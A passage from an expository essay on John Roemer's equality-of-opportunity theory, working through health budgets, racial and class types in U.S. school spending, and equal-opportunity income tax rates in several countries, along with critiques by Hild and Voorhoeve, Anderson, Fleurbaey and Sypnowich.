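|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 76 | 94 | **70** | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 56 | 74 | 60 | 78 | 67 | **65** | 56 | 65 |
| 3 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 66 | 62.5 | 61 | **60** | 61 |
| 4 | 50 | 90 | 66 | 72 | 69.5 | 61 | 50 | **69** |

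A utilitarian chooses Policy 1, which has the highest average, although the Rich live 26 years longer than the Poor at the low rank and 34 years longer at the high rank. Someone who follows the maximin rule chooses Policy 3 because nobody dies before 60, although people with good habits live hardly any longer than people with bad ones. Roemer's planner takes the lower lifespan at each rank and averages the two. The planner chooses Policy 2, where the lower lifespans are 56 at the low rank and 74 at the high rank, because their average of 65 is the highest available.

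Roemer describes his rule as egalitarian about differences due to circumstances and utilitarian about differences due to effort. If everyone belonged to one type, his planner would maximize the average, because there would be no gaps between types to close. If everyone within each type got the same result, his planner would follow the maximin rule.

His planner also needs more information than the other two. Suppose Policy 2 had produced the same four lifespans, but with the Poor living to 56 and 60 and the Rich to 74 and 78. The average would still be 67 and the lowest lifespan 56, so neither a utilitarian nor a follower of maximin would see any change. Roemer's figure would fall from 65 to 58, because he compares people of the same rank and the gaps between them would grow from 4 years to 18.

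The last column gives the rule that the economist Dirk Van de gaer proposed in 1993, which is also one of the two alternatives Roemer mentioned. It says that the planner should maximize the average of the type with the lowest average. This leads to Policy 4, where the Poor live 70 years on average and the Rich 69. However, the Poor die 16 years before the Rich at the low rank and live 18 years longer at the high rank, so the two gaps almost cancel out in the averages.

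The argument for Van de gaer's rule is that a type's average describes its members' prospects before they make their choices. If any Poor person could have lived either way, Policy 4 gives the Poor a chance of living to 90 to weigh against the risk of dying at 50. Roemer's planner looks at people after they have chosen, and asks why bad habits should shorten a Poor person's life so much more than a Rich person's.

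### Opportunity dominance

Hild and Voorhoeve (2004), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Dominance*, reject both kinds of averaging. In their view, equality of opportunity means that circumstances should make no difference to people's results. It does not specify how much better off people should be for trying harder, or for whatever else society accepts as a fair reason for inequality. But a planner who averages over ranks takes a position on that. Compared with Policy 3, Policy 2 gives the worst-off people at the low rank 4 fewer years and the worst-off people at the high rank 12 more. Roemer's planner accepts this exchange because the average rises, but someone could refuse it and be just as committed to equal opportunity.

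Hild and Voorhoeve propose a weaker test. One policy dominates another in opportunity if the worst-off type does at least as well at every rank and better at one or more. If the worst-off types are tied, the planner compares the second worst-off, and so on. The planner discards every dominated policy and chooses among the rest on other grounds. In the example, Policy 2 dominates Policies 1 and 4, since 56 is more than 50 and 74 is more than 60 and 72. Neither Policy 2 nor Policy 3 dominates the other. A utilitarian would then choose Policy 2, and a follower of maximin would choose Policy 3.

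This cautious test still narrows the health budget to a small range of options. Under Roemer and Trannoy's equations, the only undominated budgets spend between roughly $650 and $830 per case of cancer. The utilitarian figure of $1,915 is far above that range.

Hild and Voorhoeve's example uses average incomes in the United States in 1999, with race as the only circumstance and education, instead of rank, as the accepted reason for inequality. They suppose that the government can tax or pay people only according to race, and that a fifth of any money it transfers is lost.

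| Policy | White | Black | Other | Average income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 0 | 0 | 0 | $30,469 |
| Cheapest undominated policy | −$501 | +$2,436 | +$1,255 | $30,385 |
| Van de gaer's rule | −$1,157 | +$6,963 | −$650 | $30,269 |
| Roemer's formula | −$1,940 | +$9,907 | +$3,660 | $30,143 |

Van de gaer's rule makes the three groups' average incomes equal. But the "other" group, which includes Asian Americans, had more schooling on average than black people, and after paying $650 each, its members would be the poorest at every level of education. Hild and Voorhoeve say that the rule punishes them for their schooling. Both Roemer's policy and the cheapest undominated policy also dominate Van de gaer's.

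Roemer's policy is undominated but extreme. Black graduates earned so much less than white graduates that the planner keeps raising the payment to all black people until the graduates have caught up. By then, a black worker who never finished high school has almost $9,000 a year more than a white worker with the same education. The policy leaves average income lower than either utilitarianism or maximin would, although Roemer expects his rule to fall between the two. A utilitarian would make no transfers, or would choose the cheapest undominated policy after discarding the dominated ones. A follower of maximin would also choose the cheapest undominated policy.

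Much of this is due to the crude choice of transfers. When Hild and Voorhoeve let payments depend on education as well as race, Roemer's formula selects the cheapest policy that gives people with the same education the same income. A utilitarian committed to equal opportunity would choose the same policy.

They also object to how the formula handles people's reactions to a policy. Suppose the government cuts everyone's income to that of the worst-paid race at their level of education, and all white people with only a high-school diploma respond by going to college without finishing a degree. They now earn $22,330, $1,492 less than before, and nobody else has gained. Yet the average in Roemer's formula rises by $664, because they have moved to a level of education where the lowest income is higher.

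This cannot happen if the planner uses ranks, as Roemer does. People can move from one level of education to another, but a tenth of each type is always in its bottom tenth, so a policy that makes everyone worse off lowers the result at every rank. Ranks also help Van de gaer, since no type can have a larger share of high-ranking members than another. He told Hild and Voorhoeve that he would apply his rule only where the accepted reasons for inequality are unrelated to circumstances, and ranks always meet that condition. Using ranks does not answer their objection to averaging, or a smaller one about ties. If the planner could let the low-ranking Rich under Policy 2 live to 68 instead of 60 at no cost to anyone, Roemer's figure would stay at 65 and give no reason to do it. Opportunity dominance does give a reason, because it breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off.

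### A parameter for aversion to unequal opportunity

Planners may also disagree about how much average income or health is worth giving up to bring the types closer together. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, express this as a single number, θ. They score a society by

V = −(1/θ) ln Σₛ q(s) e^(−θU(s))

where q(s) is the share of the population in type s and U(s) is the average utility of its members. When the types are not too far apart, V is roughly the average utility of the whole population minus θ/2 times the variance between types. A planner with θ = 0 is a utilitarian. As θ grows, the planner gives more weight to disadvantaged types, and in the limit considers only the worst-off type. If utility simply rises in proportion to income, that limit is Van de gaer's rule.

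If utility is just years of life, a planner using this score on the four policies chooses Policy 1 when θ is below about 0.004 and Policy 4 when it is higher. The planner does not choose Policy 2 or Policy 3 at any value of θ, because the score averages within each type before comparing types, and on those averages Policy 4 is at least as good as Policies 2 and 3 for both the Rich and the Poor. The same happens with the logarithmic utility that Wienand and colleagues use for incomes. Their parameter therefore covers the range between utilitarianism and Van de gaer's rule, but not Roemer's comparison of people at the same rank.

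Wienand and colleagues applied the score to Americans born between the 1940s and the 1980s, with parents' income as the circumstance. They first estimated how closely children's incomes follow their parents'. Among people born in the 1940s, having parents who were 10 per cent richer went with an income about 2 per cent higher. For those born in the 1980s the figure was 4.4 per cent, and half of the increase came between the 1950s and 1960s cohorts. Even so, these two cohorts had almost the same average utility, and the 1960s cohort ranks higher when θ is low and lower when θ is high. Few of the comparisons between cohorts or between regions gave the same ranking for every plausible θ, so people who agree on all the facts about social mobility can still disagree about whether things got worse.

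### Does the ministry have to pry?

A planner who rewards effort might seem to need officials to inquire into how people live. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, includes Roemer among the luck egalitarians she criticizes, and charges that their view leads the state to make "demeaning and intrusive judgments of people's capacities to exercise responsibility". The philosopher Norman Daniels made a similar complaint about tests of responsibility, adding that they threaten liberty and privacy. The worry has some basis in practice, since Shaw writes in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health* that patients in Britain's National Health Service increasingly face restrictions on treatment because of unhealthy behaviour.

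Roemer replies that the critics have misunderstood how a planner would apply the method. The planner chooses which policies to consider and can exclude any that treat patients with the same disease differently. All the budgets in the health example meet this condition. A doctor who diagnoses cancer spends $686 whether the patient is rich or poor, a smoker or a marathon runner. The ministry does need to know how lifestyle affects disease in each type, but it can learn this from a small random sample of patients. Roemer suggests using the sample to test treatments both with and without the personal information, so the ministry can learn how much the information is worth before deciding whether to ask more patients for it.

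The ministry could narrow the gap in life expectancy further by spending more on a Poor cancer patient than on a Rich one, but the rule of equal treatment for equal disease prevents this. Roemer does not think justice requires equal treatment. He also does not think it is enough for justice, since the utilitarian budget treats every cancer patient alike too and leaves the Poor further behind. He accepts the restriction to protect patients' privacy and their trust in doctors. He takes a similar view of parents who read to their children. In theory a planner could even up children's chances by taxing these parents, but hardly any society would accept this, and Roemer would rather pay for more teachers so that every child has an adult to read to them.

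This answers the complaint about prying, at least for the health budget. No patient has to explain their bad habits or pay for them. The ministry holds people responsible for their lifestyles only in that it does not try to remove differences in lifespan within each type. But the complaint still applies to the example of the steelworker and the professor, whose medical bills depended on how long each had smoked compared with others like them. To apply that rule, someone would have to find out each patient's occupation, race and smoking history and then decide how much help they deserved. That is the kind of judgment Anderson had in mind, and Roemer can avoid it only by giving up the application he first used to explain his method.

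## School spending in the United States: which circumstances to count

Roemer and the labour economist Julian Betts applied the formula from the imaginary health ministry example to American schools. They used records of real people and tried several lists of circumstances, whereas the health example had only one circumstance. The objective was earning power, and the policy was spending per pupil. The study went through several versions with different figures. Roemer reported the main calculation in 2002, and the last version was Betts and Roemer's *Equalizing opportunity for racial and socioeconomic groups in the United States* (2007).

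### Types by parents' education

Betts and Roemer took their data from a survey that followed young American men for years. It recorded their parents' schooling, what their school district spent per pupil when they were 16, and their wage at 30. The men turned 16 in the late 1960s, when American schools spent about $2,500 a year on each pupil, in 1989 dollars. Some districts spent far more than others, so Betts and Roemer could estimate how much extra spending raised later wages in each type. They measured wages on a logarithmic scale, so a 10 per cent rise counts the same for a low-paid man as for a well-paid one. The planner divides the budget among the types, and every pupil of a type gets the same sum.

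Betts and Roemer first sorted the men by the schooling of their more educated parent, and later by race as well. The third column of the table shows a division of the actual budget among the types. The last column shows a division of the smallest budget that would give every type at least $2,500 per pupil.

| Circumstances listed | Type | Budget of $2,500 per pupil | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
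| Parents' education | Up to 8 years | $5,360 | $7,310 |
| | 9 to 11 years | $3,620 | $4,750 |
| | 12 years | $1,880 | $3,610 |
| | More than 12 years | $1,110 | $2,510 |
| Race and parents' education | Black, up to 10 years | $8,840 | $11,100 |
| | Black, more than 10 years | $16,260 | $23,860 |
| | White, up to 12 years | $2,610 | $3,920 |
| | White, more than 12 years | $679 | $2,500 |

When parents' education is the only circumstance counted, the planner spends almost five times as much on the sons of the least educated parents as on the sons of the most educated. Average wages are 2.6 per cent higher than if every pupil had received $2,500. Betts and Roemer explain that school spending seems to raise earnings slightly more for men whose parents had little education, so moving money towards them increases total earnings.

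Even this policy does not make the types equal. Roemer's *Equalizing Opportunities for Human Development (in One Country)* (2000) reports an earlier run of the calculation, in which the least advantaged type got nine times as much per pupil as the most advantaged. The wages of the three upper types were then nearly equal at every rank, but the sons of the least educated parents still earned less.

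Roemer did not expect any government to cut spending on the children of educated parents to $1,110. The larger budget avoids this at a cost of about $4,330 per pupil. Since real spending per pupil more than doubled in the following decades, he argues the country could have afforded the policy without cutting any school's funding. But he thinks voters dislike programmes aimed at particular groups, and he calls the school budget a "normative experiment". As an alternative, he mentions raising the school-leaving age, which applies to everyone but mostly affects disadvantaged pupils. Roemer and Betts (2003), in *Equalizing educational opportunity through educational finance reform*, found that an extra year of compulsory school would be fairly cheap but would do very little to reduce inequality of opportunity between races.

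### Adding race to the list

Black men made up 38.1 per cent of the lowest-paid fifth of the sample, about three times their share of the whole sample. Under the policy based on parents' education, the figure would have fallen only to 35.3 per cent. Black men earned less than white men whose parents had similar schooling, but a planner who left race off the list of circumstances would have counted that gap as a difference in effort.

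Counting race as a circumstance greatly changes how much is spent on each student. When only parents' education counts, a black boy whose mother went to college belongs to the most advantaged type and gets $1,110 a year. When race counts too, he gets $16,260. The same change reduces spending on a white boy whose parents both left school after eight years from $5,360 to $2,610. The planner uses the same formula and survey data in both cases.

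The list of circumstances also determines whether equal opportunity lowers average wages. When it includes race and parents' education, average wages are 2 per cent lower than under equal spending, instead of 2.6 per cent higher. In the later version of the study, Betts and Roemer also tried types based on race alone. If neither race was to get less than the national average, schools would have had to spend nine times as much on each black pupil as on each white one, and total wages would have fallen by about 5 per cent.

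The planner spends almost twice as much on black boys with better-educated parents as on black boys with less-educated parents. Roemer gives two reasons. The type with better-educated parents is about a quarter of the size of the type made up of white boys with less-educated parents, so taking $100 from each of those white boys pays for an extra $400 for each boy in the smaller type. Betts and Roemer also estimated that spending did very little to raise the wages of black boys with less-educated parents. Roemer therefore warns against concluding that a black boy with better-educated parents was worse off than a white boy with less-educated parents, because the sums depend on how cheaply the planner can help each type as well as on how much help it needs.

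The formula does support the narrower conclusion that, even at $16,260 a year, the better-off black type had the lowest wages, or tied for the lowest, at some ranks. Only the lowest wage at each rank counts toward the average. If this type had earned more than some other type at every rank, the planner could have raised the average by moving a little of its money to a type that was lowest at some rank, as long as the money raised wages there.

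The order of the two black types is not reliable. In the 2000 version, the poorer one got more, $12,910 against $9,410. That version divided both races by whether a parent had finished high school, while the later one divided black families at ten years of schooling and white families at twelve. The better-off black type was therefore smaller and even cheaper to subsidize in the earlier version, yet it got less, so its small size cannot fully explain the $16,260. The estimate of how much spending helped the poorer type probably matters more. In 2000, Roemer also took the large sum for black boys with educated parents as a sharp sign that being black was the more severe disadvantage, which is close to the inference he called too hasty two years later.

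The overall shift towards black pupils is more stable. The first version of the study put spending on black pupils at six to ten times that on white pupils, and even the low end of the later version's margin of error implied a large reallocation.

### Can class stand in for race?

Many Americans would prefer policies that help disadvantaged people without mentioning race. Bagenstos writes in *On Class-Not-Race* that people argued for this approach throughout the civil rights era, and the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Rise of Economic Affirmative Action* (2026) still argues for it in university admissions. But Roemer concluded from the school figures that a society wanting to reduce racial inequality in wages would probably have to list race explicitly as a circumstance. He called the evidence only suggestive, because some combination of other characteristics might capture most of the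 social consequences of race.

That qualification matters because class in this study means only parents' years of schooling, and black and white Americans do not get the same rewards from the same schooling. CEPR's *The Continuing Power of White Preferences in Employment* reports that black unemployment is higher than white unemployment at every level of education, and about twice as high at most levels. Black workers need an associate's degree, usually two years of college, to do even slightly better at finding work than white high school dropouts. A black boy and a white boy whose parents had equal schooling may therefore grow up with unequal family incomes and later be treated unequally by employers. A measure of class that included family wealth and neighbourhood would capture some of the difference in income but little of the difference in treatment.

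States have since tried something like the class-based policy. Emily Rauscher and Jeremy Fiel studied school funding reforms between 1990 and 2022 that were meant to give more money to poor districts. According to AERA's *State School Finance Reforms Increased Racial and Ethnic Funding Inequities* (2025), the reforms reduced the gap between the richest and poorest districts by over $1,300 per pupil on average. But they increased the spending advantage of districts with few black pupils by $900, and those with few Hispanic pupils by $1,000. The reforms were least effective in states where school districts were highly segregated.

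The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, is more optimistic. It thinks racial gaps in funding generally disappear once a state closes the gaps by class, with exceptions in a few states. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Rauscher and Fiel also find that most states now fund districts fairly evenly by race, and that much of the remaining inequality is between rich and poor states, which no single state's reform can address. But they still disagree with Fordham about how the reforms affected racial gaps.

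Both sides count dollars spent on schools. Betts and Roemer assume a planner who delivers the extra money exactly as intended, and the racial gap in wages still hardly changes. This makes their result harder for supporters of class-based policy to answer.

School spending may also be the wrong tool. If employers pay black men less than equally qualified white men, a planner who controls only school budgets has to compensate by giving black boys a much more expensive education. The economist Richard Freeman concluded that employers' responses to anti-discrimination law were the main cause of black Americans' economic progress after 1964. A planner who could strengthen or enforce such laws might have brought the types closer together for far less money.

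Freeman also found that this progress was uneven. The largest gains went to black women (compared with white women), to highly educated and skilled young black men, and to black people from more advantaged homes. Family background had previously made little difference to black Americans' education or economic position, but in this period it began to matter more. A planner who listed only race would have given every black boy the same sum, and would then have credited those from advantaged homes with trying harder. Listing parents' education as well removes part of this mistake, but it also leaves fewer men in each type, which makes estimates such as the one behind the $16,260 less certain. (Researchers in Sweden have used population registers to build much finer types.)

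### Sex and disability

Betts and Roemer's calculation left out women. Betts (1996), in *The Impact of School Resources on Women's Earnings and Educational Attainment*, noted that all 23 studies in his earlier review of school spending and earnings covered only men. He then used a survey that followed women from 1968 to 1991. He found no significant connection between white women's wages and their schools' resources, but the estimated effects for black women were larger, and several were significant. Based on these estimates, a planner could raise black women's wages through school budgets but might not be able to raise white women's.

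Sex also differs from the other circumstances. Girls are born into black and white families, and into educated and uneducated ones, in about the same proportions as boys, so family characteristics cannot serve as a proxy for sex. Sisters and brothers often attend the same schools, so giving some districts more money does little to favour one sex. Wages are also an awkward objective when some women have no paid job. Betts used a statistical correction for this, but a planner also needs to rank everyone. Ranking only women with jobs leaves the others out of the calculation, while counting their wages as zero puts a mother who stays at home with her children at the bottom of her type, as though she had made no effort.

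Disabled children were among the worst served by American schools in the years Betts and Roemer studied. Caron (2025), in *The Short- and Long-Term Impacts of Expanding Public Education for Disabled Students*, cites an official estimate that only 36 per cent of them got the services they needed at school in 1967–68. Some sat in ordinary classes without help, and some schools refused to admit disabled children at all. Two thirds of adults in institutions for people with intellectual disabilities had received no education.

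Disability is a difficult circumstance to use for dividing people into types, though it seems an obvious one to list. A single disabled type would include a boy with dyslexia, a deaf boy and a boy who had spent his childhood in an institution. The boy with dyslexia would probably rank near the top of that type, and the planner would mistake his milder disability for greater effort. Separate types for each condition and degree of severity would avoid this, but many would be too small for Roemer's method.

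Another difficulty arises when help has little effect. Roemer and Trannoy describe a disabled man, Bob, who gets half as much welfare as Andrea from any given amount of wealth. If school spending similarly raises the wages of severely disabled people only slightly, and they have the lowest wages at every rank, the planner must keep taking money from other pupils until another type becomes equally badly paid at some rank. But if spending does not raise their wages at all, the formula gives the planner no reason to spend anything on them.

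Schooling affects more than disabled people's wages, as Caron's own results show. Between 1949 and 1980, every state passed a law requiring public schools to educate disabled children, and Caron compared people by how old they were when their state's law took effect. Disabled people who were below school age at the time gained about 0.23 years of education. They were also 2.9 percentage points more likely to have worked by the age of 25 to 35, and more likely to head their own households. More mothers of disabled children took jobs.

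Other pupils did not lose out. Non-disabled children below school age gained 0.24 years of education, and non-disabled people's employment rose by 2.8 percentage points. School districts increased spending per pupil by up to 15 per cent, mostly by raising property taxes. Caron calculates that the laws eventually brought in more public revenue than they cost. By contrast, Betts and Roemer's planner has to divide a fixed sum, and so can help one type only by taking money from another.

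### How much school spending raises wages

The enormous differences in the planner's budget come largely from the small estimated effect of spending. When Betts and Roemer divided the men by race, 10 per cent more spending per pupil was associated with wages only about 1.2 per cent higher. At that rate, if one type earns 20 per cent more than another, closing the gap through school spending alone would require spending more than four times as much on the poorer type. If 10 per cent more spending raised wages by 7 per cent, the planner would need to spend only about 30 per cent more. Some later studies of court-ordered funding reforms estimate effects about that large for spending increases that lasted throughout children's schooling.

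The later approach has some advantages. Betts and Roemer knew only what a man's district spent when he was 16, which is a rough guide to his whole education, and districts that spend more differ from others in many ways. Later researchers studied funding changes imposed on districts from outside. Rothstein and Schanzenbach (2021), in *Does Money Still Matter?*, found that funding reforms after 1990 raised annual earnings. The reforms also led more pupils to finish high school and go to college, especially black pupils and women. Biasi (2019), in *School Finance Equalization Increases Intergenerational Mobility*, studied reforms passed between 1986 and 2004 and found that more equal school revenues improved children's chances of moving up the income scale, particularly if they came from poor families.

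Evidence from Mississippi before 1940 also casts doubt on the estimate that money did very little for the poorer black type. NBER's *Returns to School Spending on Black Students* describes a study of the state's schools when districts spent about $5 a year on each black pupil and $25 on each white one. An extra dollar a year raised the share of black pupils completing sixth grade by 1.5 percentage points, from 45 per cent. The researchers estimate that equal spending would have given black pupils two more years of education. The schools were desperately poor and the figures measure years of schooling instead of wages, so they cannot replace Betts and Roemer's estimate.

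If spending has a larger effect than Betts and Roemer thought, the planner can equalize opportunities with a much less lopsided budget, as Roemer expected. But a larger effect would not necessarily make class a better substitute for race. The class-based policy spends the same sum on black and white boys whose parents have the same education, so the gap between them narrows only if the money helps black boys more. Rothstein and Schanzenbach's results on schooling suggest that it might, but Betts and Roemer's low estimate for the poorer black type suggests otherwise.

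The exact sums are less trustworthy than the direction the money moves. At $16,260, the planner is spending more than six times the national average, and Betts and Roemer had to project their estimates far beyond what ordinary districts spent. Roemer also acknowledges that the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. If schools produced many more highly trained workers, employers might pay less for that training. Parents would react too. Biasi notes that families move between districts in response to funding reforms, and Caron found that pupils shifted from private to public schools as the public ones improved. Few college-educated parents would leave their sons in a school that spent $679 a year on them, and their spending on private lessons or schools would reopen part of the gap.

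## Income tax in ten countries: how much effort should be rewarded

If the children of less-educated parents still earn less after schooling, a government can make up some of the difference through taxes and cash benefits. Roemer, Aaberge and colleagues (2003), in *To what extent do fiscal regimes equalize opportunities for income acquisition*, calculated how far rich countries did this in the early 1990s and what tax would satisfy Roemer's formula. Roemer's 2002 summary of the results covers ten countries, and the published study adds France.

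### One tax rate and one payment

The study uses records of men who headed households, most of them aged 25 to 40. It sorts them into three types by the education of their more educated parent or, in Britain and France, by their father's occupation. The planner chooses one tax rate, a, and one cash payment, c, for everyone. A man who earns x takes home (1 − a)x + c. Real tax codes are more complicated, but a straight line fitted the relation between earnings and take-home income closely in most countries, and least closely in Sweden and Denmark. Each country's observed tax rate comes from the slope of its line, so it includes social security contributions and the loss of benefits as earnings rise.

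The planner has to raise as much for public services as the real government did, and pays out any further revenue in cash. Higher taxes also make people work less. Roemer and his co-authors assume an elasticity of 0.06, so a man whose take-home pay per hour falls by 10 per cent works about 0.6 per cent less.

Since everyone faces the same tax, it never changes the order of people's incomes. The least advantaged type has the lowest income at every rank before tax, and therefore also after it. As in the health ministry's problem, the formula then amounts to maximizing the average for that type. The best tax rate is

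a = 1 − (η / (1 + η)) × (B / (B − A))

where η is the elasticity, A is the average income of the least advantaged type before tax, and B is the average for everyone. If the answer is negative, the planner sets the rate at zero.

| Country | Observed tax rate | Equal-opportunity tax rate | Resulting change in average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 23.2% | 81.9% | −8.0% |
| Britain | 36.4% | 70.9% | −4.6% |
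| United States | 24.3% | 64.7% | −4.5% |
| Spain | 37.6% | 60.5% | −2.7% |
| France | 31.3% | 57.8% | −2.9% |
| Belgium | 53.1% | 53.5% | 0.0% |
| Netherlands | 53.3% | 47.4% | +0.7% |
| West Germany | 36.4% | 0% | +2.8% |
| Norway | 39.3% | 0% | +3.0% |
| Denmark | 44.0% | 0% | +3.5% |
| Sweden | 52.4% | 0% | +4.6% |

Roemer and colleagues also used as a baseline a tax that paid for public services and gave nobody any cash. They measured how much of the possible gain over that baseline each country had achieved for its least advantaged type. Italy had achieved 16 per cent, the United States 20 per cent, Britain 62 per cent and Spain 75 per cent. They describe the last five countries in the table as overtaxing, since these redistribute more than equal opportunity requires. They could not calculate a rate for East Germany, where the income curves of two types crossed.

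### Why the Danish rate is zero

With an elasticity of 0.06, the formula gives a rate of zero whenever the least advantaged type earns within about 5.7 per cent of the national average. In Denmark, these men earned 209,000 kroner a year on average, and the average for all men in the sample was 216,000, so they were only about 3 per cent behind. Taxing everyone in order to pay everyone would bring them very little, and the loss of earnings would cost them more. At a rate of zero, each man instead pays the same lump sum of about 54,000 kroner for public services, whatever he earns. (The study ignores the fact that the poorest men could not pay it.)

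Low inequality between the types only partly explains Denmark's zero rate. The least advantaged type earned 83 per cent as much as the most advantaged in both Denmark and the Netherlands, yet the Dutch rate is 47.4 per cent. The difference comes mainly from the size of the types. The averages imply that the least advantaged type made up roughly two thirds of the Danish sample or more, but less than two fifths of the Dutch one. When most people belong to the disadvantaged type, they pay most of the tax that funds their own cash payments. Denmark's rate therefore depends partly on where the researchers drew the line between types. Roemer accepted that dividing parents' education into six levels instead of three would have made the countries look less equal. In Belgium, defining types by parents' occupation instead of their education cuts the equal-opportunity rate from 53.5 to 27.8 per cent.

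The rates also depend on the assumed response to taxes, so the ordering of the countries is more reliable than any of the rates. When Roemer and colleagues halved the elasticity to 0.03, the American rate rose to 81.5 per cent and the Norwegian rate from zero to 25.5 per cent, while Denmark and Sweden stayed at zero. At an elasticity of 0.25, which is higher than any they tried, their formula would give a rate of zero whenever the least advantaged type was within 20 per cent of the national average. American men of that type were about 17 per cent below the average, so the United States would also be overtaxing.

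The Danish figures also do not show that Denmark could abolish redistribution and keep its equality. Roemer suggests three reasons why the types earned such similar incomes before tax: a fairly homogeneous population, good schools and, perhaps most important, a wage policy that kept pay differences small. Some sociologists cited in the study think that low income inequality itself helps to equalize children's education. If they are right, men who lost income under the new tax would have sons with worse chances, and differences between the types would begin to grow. The calculation would miss this effect because it covers only one generation.

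### IQ as a circumstance

Roemer and colleagues thought the northern countries might also have been compensating people for circumstances that the study had left out, above all natural ability. They therefore considered it too hasty to conclude that these countries wanted equal results instead of equal opportunities. For the United States, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, they had other surveys that recorded IQ scores from youth. They split each of the three types into men with above-average and below-average scores, making six types.

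The main surveys did not record IQ, so the researchers simulated it. They used the other surveys to find what share of each type scored above average at each level of income, then assigned high and low scores at random in those proportions. Among Americans with the least educated parents, 15 per cent of the poorest fifth had above-average scores, compared with 88 per cent of the richest fifth of those with the most educated parents.

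Counting IQ as a circumstance does not require a view on whether it comes from genes or upbringing, since a child chooses neither. Part of a score may reflect hard work, but Roemer does not hold children responsible for that either. This reasoning fits the Danish, Swedish and Dutch tests, which the boys took between the ages of 12 and 14, better than the American ones, which some men took at 23.

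| Country | Rate with parents' education only | Rate with IQ added |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.7% | 72.3% |
| Netherlands | 47% | 70% |
| Sweden | 0% | 25.7% |
| Denmark | 0% | 0% |

The Netherlands now taxes too little instead of too much. Sweden still taxes too much, but its planner would keep some redistribution. In Denmark, the lowest of the six types earned only 71 per cent as much as the highest, a wider gap than Sweden's, and the planner still chooses a lump sum. The researchers thought that using four levels of IQ might have changed this. Roemer added that if the planner could tax each type at a different rate, probably no country would count as having fully equalized opportunities.

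These changes make the types smaller or give the planner better ways to help them, but none gives the planner a reason to care about inequality among people of the same type.

### Who loses from the Danish policy

The study reports averages, but its equations also allow rough estimates for individuals. Under Denmark's actual system, a man who earned 100,000 kroner took home about 97,000. Under the equal-opportunity policy, he would work and earn slightly more, but would have about 50,000 left after paying the lump sum. A man who earned 400,000 would see his take-home income rise from 265,000 to 360,000. Everyone earning less than about 200,000 kroner would lose, including many sons of the least educated parents. But the average for that type would rise by about 4,000 kroner, and the planner considers only this average.

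In the United States, the same formula favours low earners. It would raise the cash payment from about $2,000 a year to $13,600, which would help poor men of every type. This help is a by-product of heavy taxes that the planner sets because incomes differ widely between types. If every type had the same share of rich and poor, the planner would accept any amount of inequality.

The planner puts all inequality within a type down to effort, which the tax study admits is arbitrary. The Danish man who loses half his income may have been lazy, or his employer may have gone bankrupt. (Swedish registers have since allowed economists to examine how much of the inequality within types is really effort.)

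Even with a perfect measure of effort, we would still have to decide how much to reward it. Suppose half of each type tries hard and half does not. In one country, the two halves earn 400,000 and 100,000 kroner, and in another they earn 300,000 and 200,000. In both countries, parents' education makes no difference to anyone's chances and the average income is 250,000, so Roemer's formula ranks them equally. Someone who thinks 400,000 is too large a reward for effort, or 100,000 too little to live on, has to justify that view on grounds other than the formula.

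### Fleurbaey and Roemer on the reward for effort

The economist Marc Fleurbaey took up this problem in an exchange with Roemer in 2012. He distinguished two principles that people often treat as one when discussing equal opportunity. Under the principle of compensation, a planner should remove inequalities due to circumstances. The principle of reward concerns how results should vary among people in the same circumstances.

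Roemer's answer to how much effort should be rewarded is to average over ranks, to which Hild and Voorhoeve objected. Another answer is that the state should give the same help to everyone with the same circumstances and let them keep what they make of it. Suppose a government has 10,000 kroner to spend on training two men from similar families. Each krone spent would raise the harder-working man's earnings by two kroner and the other man's by one. A planner who maximizes average earnings spends all the money on the first man. A planner who believes in equal help spends 5,000 on each. A third planner, worried about poverty, might spend it all on the second man. All three can agree that parents' education should not affect anyone's income.

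Fleurbaey also defends respecting people's own preferences, which is difficult for a planner who judges people's advantage by their income. Two men could earn the same hourly wage, but one might work a four-day week to spend more time with his children. Measured by income, he is worse off, although he prefers his life to the other man's. If men of his type generally valued free time more than other types did, the planner would see a disadvantaged type and transfer money to it.

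Roemer and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They admitted that the people in their model care about leisure as well as income, and that a planner who wanted to avoid paternalism might equalize opportunities for welfare instead. They chose income because their formula requires adding up results and comparing them between people, and nobody knows how to do this reliably with welfare. They expected the results to be similar either way. The difficulty of measuring welfare is a sensible reason for an economist to use income in a calculation, but it does not show that the man with the four-day week is worse off.

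Roemer would not respect every preference, and he gives the example of a poor boy who came to place little value on education. This view is hard to apply to income tax, because the same low income may come from a considered choice of free time or from having given up hope of a better job, and tax records do not show which.

Fleurbaey also warns that holding people responsible can be harsh on those who use their opportunities badly. They get no compensation, because their circumstances were no worse than other people's. If a man had a fair chance of a good income and wasted it, the Danish planner would still charge him 54,000 kroner a year. Roemer conceded that he did not know the right reward for effort, and proposed a separate limit on inequality alongside equal opportunity.

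Such a limit might cost little in Denmark. Suppose the planner had to make sure the man earning 100,000 kroner took home at least 80,000. A tax rate of about 28 per cent would be enough, according to the tax study's equations. He would take home some 30,000 kroner more than under the lump-sum tax, and the average for the least advantaged type would be only about 2,000 kroner lower. But equal opportunity gives no reason to choose 80,000 instead of 60,000 or 100,000. The planner needs a view about poverty, or about how much inequality a society can tolerate, and the tax rate depends mostly on that view.

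A limit also changes what responsibility means in the theory, because people then bear the consequences of their choices only up to a point. That seems to me closer to how most countries treat people in need, but it makes equal opportunity one aim of a just tax system among others.

### Equal results or a flexible tool?

The philosopher Christine Sypnowich would give the reward for effort a much smaller role. In her final response to a forum in Boston Review (2023), she argued that equal opportunity is compatible with large inequalities in income, health and education, and that egalitarians should ask how well people's lives are going, which she calls flourishing. She gives the example of commentators who suggested denying treatment to people who refused vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic and then fell ill. Sypnowich understands the reaction but thinks egalitarians have to reject it.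 None of her critics in the forum opposed essential medical care for everyone either, so she asks what choice and responsibility add to their view.

Roemer replied in "Designing for Outcomes", part of Boston Review's *Opportunity after Neoliberalism* project. According to Sypnowich, he argued that the theory is "neither left- nor right-wing", because how much redistribution it requires depends on the goals a society sets. If things beyond people's control mostly shape their lives, choice hardly matters and the theory requires a great deal of redistribution, especially towards children. Roemer has since written that the left uses the theory to stress compensation for disadvantage, while the right uses it to stress rewards for effort. He associates talk of what people deserve for their effort with the right.

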